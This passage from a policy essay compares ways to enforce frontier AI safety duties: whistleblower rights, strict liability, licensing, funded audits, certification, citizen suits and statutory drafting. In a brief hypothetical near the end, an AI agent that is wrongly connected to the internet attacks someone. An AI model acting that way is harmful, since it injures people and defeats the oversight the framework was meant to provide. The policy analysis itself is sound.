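Among the evaluators, METR and Transluce are non-profits, while Goodfire is a company whose private investors include Anthropic. The Illinois Senate's text would therefore bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, though the same rule would not stop it from auditing OpenAI.

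Bank supervision also shows that statutory access does not prevent capture. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. A company that can decline to renew an agreement has even more influence over people who want to keep their access.

### What employees can sue over

Developers' employees often know about a danger before regulators do. Before these laws, some had little protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened their equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

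SB 53 bans a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An employee who is punished for such a report can sue. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the remedies as damages, court orders and legal fees. Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

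This private right of action avoids several weaknesses of a right to human review. The employee knows what happened to her, her lost salary and shares are worth enough for a lawyer to take the case, and the court can award fees. She can also act before a disaster occurs. But because her suit concerns her job, a judge who rules for her can award damages or reinstate her, and cannot order the company to withdraw the model she warned about.

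The right is also narrow. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a company has broken no law, but a safety tester and a sales manager there both learn that its model could help cause an accident that would kill 20 people. SB 53 protects neither, because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 casualties. If the accident would kill 100 people, SB 53 protects the tester but not the sales manager. Luskin (2025) credits the act with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of employee rights, but mainly argues that the protections fall short.

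Older employment law fills part of the gap, much as older consumer law did in Bonta's suit. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, so it would protect the sales manager if she reported that her company had ignored its own framework. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and applies to any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, and also protects contractors and former staff.

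No employee appears to have sued under SB 53's whistleblower section in its first eleven months. That may mean that companies have not retaliated, that employees have settled privately or left quietly, or that few employees qualify. An arbitration clause could also keep a dispute out of public view. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year on the reports that covered employees have made, which will show for the first time whether anyone is making them.

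## Which forms of frontier obligation have been proposed, and how each would hold up

Lawyers, researchers and legislators have proposed stronger obligations for frontier developers than current laws impose. Some of the proposals would give individuals a larger role, but none copies the right to human review.

### Why a right to contest a decision does not fit

If a right requires a victim, nobody can use it while the harm is still preventable. A rejected applicant can ask for human review because a company made a decision about her in particular. Suppose instead that a frontier developer skips a test of whether its new model can help someone make a pathogen, and the omission adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 Americans. That is one expected death, or an extra risk of about 1 in 330 million for each person in the country. The developer has made no decision about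 any of them, and after *TransUnion* a federal court would not award damages for a risk of future harm. If the outbreak happened, the families of the dead would have claims, but at $10 million per death they could seek $1 trillion, which few developers, if any, could pay.

People could still hold other kinds of rights against a frontier developer.

| Right | Who could use it | When | What a court could order |
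|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Injured people and their families | After the harm | Money |
| Whistleblower claim | The developer's staff | After retaliation or, in some laws, after a breach | Damages, reinstatement or penalties |
| Access to safety information | Anyone the statute names | When the developer withholds it | Disclosure |
| Citizen suit | Groups that meet the statute's conditions | When the developer breaches a duty | Compliance and penalties |

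The frontier laws let an employee sue over her own punishment. The federal False Claims Act goes further by letting insiders who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, usually 15 to 30%. A right to information can also let people sue without the usual kind of injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information they believed a statute entitled them to see.

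Most of these rights depend on a compliance duty. A group cannot sue over a safety framework that no law required, and nobody can demand a test report that the developer never had to write. Compensation is the exception, because ordinary liability law already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause. For frontier AI, the choice is therefore more about who could enforce a duty than about whether to have rights or duties.

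### Strict liability and insurance

A blasting company that throws rubble onto a neighbour must pay even if it took care. This rule, called strict liability, applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence.

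Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of the $1 trillion claim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller accidents, so that the developer pays in advance for the larger risk it ran.

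Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident through the same weakness. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million, but the developer would expect to pay only $500,000 in ordinary damages for the accident. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

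An award that large might not survive an appeal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 200 times. But the Court has also let judges consider the harm that was likely to result, so the outcome is uncertain.

A developer could also prevent the small accidents that trigger lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replies that the punitive damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. A developer would then owe the most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. But a jury would have to estimate that correlation for a disaster that has never happened.

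The third part of the proposal would require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Weil. Insurers would have reason to inspect a developer before selling it a policy. If no insurer would sell one, the requirement would have the same effect as refusing the developer a licence.

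Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, would give liability a smaller role. They worry that some companies won't keep their safety practices up to date, and that competition will push others to do the same. They think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators have adopted rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the core problem directly by making developers pay for risks they now impose on others for free. Weil also argues that a regulator must know which precaution to require, while a company facing liability has to work that out itself.

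Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make a developer strictly liable if its models caused 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue alone or as a class, the attorney general could seek penalties, and the developer could not use the model's autonomy as a defence. However, the bill requires no insurance and has no formula for punitive damages, so victims of the worst disasters might collect little. Its ban on arbitration clauses would probably not protect users who had accepted one, just as California's limit on such clauses failed in *Concepcion*. Victims who had accepted no terms would be unaffected.

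Liability does not depend on an agency whose budget a legislature could cut, but a legislature could still weaken it by capping damages or granting immunity. The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits what they owe after an accident. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065, so an insured liability scheme can evidently last for generations when the industry gets a limit on what it owes in return.

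### Procedural duties under a regulator

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, argued that self-regulation would probably be insufficient and suggested disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, and a supervisory authority that could penalise developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) refines this approach by applying the rules to the developer as a whole, because some risks, such as an insider sabotaging an internal safety system or algorithmic secrets leaking, have little to do with any one model.

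The main objection to procedural duties is that a developer can satisfy them on paper. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework in general terms. Bullock proposes letting a federal agency set minimum standards for what a framework contains.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, follows this approach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements. Developers would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored its framework for a month could owe $30 million.

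The effect of such powers depends on who holds them. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has signalled scepticism about AI safety, but thinks Congress should create the powers anyway, because a later administration may want them and expertise takes years to build. That is a reasonable bet for a law that has to last, though New York City's bias audit law shows that a statute can remain unchanged and still achieve little if officials don't use it.

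### Licensing

Under a licensing scheme, a developer could not train or release a model without prior approval. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) argues for licences throughout a system's life because self-regulation may not be enough. The best argument for licensing is that it makes developers come to the regulator, whereas a regulator that only penalises breaches has to find them first.

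AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* objects that malicious actors can train models without a licence. A supporter could answer that licensing may still be useful if it binds the few companies that train the most capable models, since those companies are easy to find. This answer becomes weaker as training gets cheaper and more groups reach the same capabilities.

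*Governing AI R&D* (2025) warns that developers could challenge an approval scheme under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. Developers have more reason to sue over a ban on release than over a reporting duty, because a ban stops a product. A ban is also harder to enact. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

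Officials can restrict releases even without a licensing statute. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's "voluntary" framework for frontier models a de facto licensing regime. Such a restriction can start within a day, but the next official can drop it just as quickly, and the affected company has few procedural protections.

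If a legislature halved a licensing agency's budget, the licensing requirement would still protect the public at first, because developers could not sell unapproved models. But applications would then pile up, and developers would press for faster approval. The FAA responded to a similar staff shortage by letting Boeing's employees do more of the checking. Fees can reduce the pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products, although an agency funded by fees has a reason to keep applicants happy.

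### Audits, and who pays for them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed audit proposal. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, which promotes such audits. Auditors would examine the whole company and check developers' safety claims against confidential evidence, including staff interviews and internal records. Four assurance levels describe how far an auditor can rule out deception.

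| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own information, about particular systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | More non-public information and a look at company-wide risks | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Continuous access and technical verification, to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI now and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois act is $1 million, so a developer that skipped a level 2 audit could save about as much as the maximum first fine.

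To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer, require waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer, and ban payment that depends on the audit's result. They add that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They list other funding sources, such as insurers, an industry levy and a regulator-run pool, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work. They do say progress is needed by the end of 2026.

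*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends paying auditors from a pooled fund that the law would require developers to pay into. One body would decide which auditors qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign them to developers and pay them. Neither developers nor auditors would help govern the fund. The paper cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The best evidence for this design comes from Gujarat, where pollution audits became more honest when auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund.

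Industry's main objection is that nobody knows how to do these audits. Fields (2026), testifying for the trade association NetChoice against the Illinois bill, argued that no methodology, certification or licensing exists for frontier safety auditors and that the bill creates no way to develop them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak. The Illinois audit duty starts only in 2028, which leaves time to prepare, and few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. But Fields has a point about the lack of audit criteria. Bullock adds that the Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors, so competition between them could reward whichever firm is easiest on its clients.

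A pooled fund concentrates the risk of capture in one administrator. Compulsory fees can secure the fund's income, but powerful opponents can still try to abolish it. The American board that oversees financial auditors is also funded by compulsory fees, yet in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold it into the SEC. Only the Senate's procedural rules kept that measure out of the final budget law.

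### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Another way to get audits is to reward developers for accepting them. Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to apply. Certification would protect developers from liability when customers misuse their models. California's SB 813 began in a similar form, although Pillsbury notes that its liability defence excluded intentional misconduct.

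Unlike bias audits and human review, the bargain gives developers a reason to defend the scheme. But it puts victims at a disadvantage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the original bill an "immunity shield" and reported opposition from the state's Chamber of Commerce and its plaintiffs' lawyers. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the proposal appeared. Supporters reply that the state could withdraw a lax certifier's authorisation, but by then developers may have had the protection for years.

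The certifier's standards could also slip a little every year, while the legal protection would stay fixed unless legislators or judges changed it. A safer version would end the protection automatically when the certifier loses its authorisation, or would turn it into evidence that a jury can weigh. Connecticut chose something close to the second option in 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass verification in its pilot scheme can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. California dropped the defence altogether.

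### Citizen suits on the environmental model

The Clean Air Act has let citizens sue polluters since 1970, because Congress feared that agencies would not enforce it fully. A group must normally give the company and the regulators 60 days' warning, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation. A judge can order the company to comply, impose penalties that go to the government, and make the company pay the group's legal fees. Deseret News (2025) quotes the National Environmental Law Center, a non-profit, as having brought more than 100 cases since 1990 and secured over $200 million in penalties and pollution cuts. Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* argues that such suits matter most when an administration stops enforcing the law.

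Critics think private suits attract the wrong plaintiffs. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) describes private rights of action over AI as "vigilante actions" by for-profit lawyers, and a 2025 bill in Congress would end citizen suits under the Clean Air Act. Citizen suits modeled on environmental law would avoid part of this problem because the plaintiffs keep no penalties, but lawyers can still earn fees and a group might sue for publicity.

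Citizen suits fit frontier AI poorly in two respects. First, a federal court will hear a group's suit only if a member has suffered or faces a concrete injury. Someone who fishes in a polluted river can show one, but showing one from a developer's skipped test is much harder. A state legislature could let its own courts hear such cases. Second, groups would have less evidence. Factories with water pollution permits must file public reports on their discharges, so a group can often prove a breach from the company's own numbers, but frontier developers' incident reports are confidential. Citizen suits would therefore achieve little without a duty to publish audit findings.

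### One obligation under three enforcement designs

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer might promise in its framework to test AI agents only on computers without an internet connection, and a team might then connect them anyway. The simplest form of the law leaves enforcement to a regulator. A stronger form also lets an engineer report the breach and sue if the company punishes her. The most complete form adds a yearly check of the developer's logs by an outside auditor whom a public fund selects and pays.

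| What happens | Regulator alone | Regulator and whistleblowers | Regulator, whistleblowers and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature halves the regulator's budget | Routine checks probably stop | The engineer can still report, but fewer officials can act | The auditor still looks and publishes the findings |
| The legislature postpones the start date | No duty yet, so no breach | Only a law that covers reports of danger protects her | The audit market may collapse before it starts |
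| Federal law displaces the state statute | The state duty ends | General employment law still protects some reports | The state audit ends unless a federal one replaces it |

Halving a regulator's budget can reduce enforcement by far more than half. Suppose the regulator has twelve staff. Six process registrations, read incident reports and write the annual report that the statute requires, while the other six check whether developers follow their frameworks. After the cut, the agency must still do what the statute requires, so it will probably lose the six who check. New York, like Illinois, is protected against such a cut because its developers pay assessments that support the regulator (Cooley, 2026). The fee in the FRONTIER Act's registration section would cover only the cost of registration.

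The engineer can sue without the regulator, but her lawsuit concerns her job. Nobody punishes the developer for the breach unless an official acts on her report or the law lets her sue on the state's behalf, as the False Claims Act does in fraud cases. The auditor can't impose a fine either, but publishing a finding warns the developer's customers and insurers, and the finding can serve as evidence if someone is later hurt. The auditor therefore adds the most to this design when the budget is cut.

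A postponement undermines all three designs more evenly. Before the start date, the promise to isolate the test computers is not yet a legal duty, and many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. Bullock makes this criticism of the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, and prefers a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. That wording would protect the engineer whatever the start date. A postponement would hurt audit firms most, because they must hire staff before the first mandatory audit and would lose their clients. Legislators could reduce the damage by giving the whistleblower section and the audit fund earlier start dates.

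Whether federal law would displace a state obligation depends on the wording. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the June draft's three-year freeze would cover state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models but would spare common-law remedies and generally applicable laws. The state could no longer enforce the framework duty, but it could still sue over misleading public statements, and injured people could seek compensation. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would be at greater risk of preemption than ordinary negligence law because it names AI development as the dangerous activity.

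According to MLex (2026), the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on transparency, audits or incident reports, but the bill had not advanced by September. It would replace them with a nearly identical federal duty. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce it, so the duty would still have several enforcers. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. The US attorney general could therefore file first and settle for little.

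### Drafting choices that affect survival

The FRONTIER Act sets one fixed start date and one conditional one. Within a year of enactment, large developers would need an audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an outside verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate. This second duty would start a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take a client, so an Under Secretary could postpone it indefinitely by licensing nobody, without any change to the law.

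Congress avoided this problem in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed its deadlines, the law would ban companies from putting the untreated waste in the ground. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the last of them in May 1990, when the final deadline fell. A frontier law could similarly require government testers to assess the largest developers until the government has licensed a verifier.

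**Cure periods**, which give a company time to correct a violation, make sense for a missing page in a published framework, because the company can add the page and nobody is worse off. They make less sense when a company fails to follow its framework. If a developer breaks its framework by letting an agent onto the internet and the agent attacks someone, disconnecting the computer within 60 days doesn't undo the attack. A statute could allow a cure for publication errors but not for failures to follow the framework. Colorado's 60-day warning covers any breach a company can fix.

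**Sunset clauses.** A law with an expiry date lapses unless a new majority renews it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had broad support but lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress missed the deadline during a budget dispute. An expiry date therefore belongs on the displacement of state law rather than on the safety duty. The June draft puts a three-year limit on that displacement, but Bullock expects the freeze to block stronger state laws just as the risks become harder to deny.

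**Statute or agency rules.** Detail in a statute is harder to weaken quietly, but it also goes out of date. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would let the Under Secretary raise that threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the agency could not extend the law to cover them. Any change it made to the threshold would shrink the law's coverage, much as the SEC's redefinitions shrank the auditor's check. A drafter who wanted the duty to last would set a minimum in the statute that the agency can tighten but only Congress can relax.
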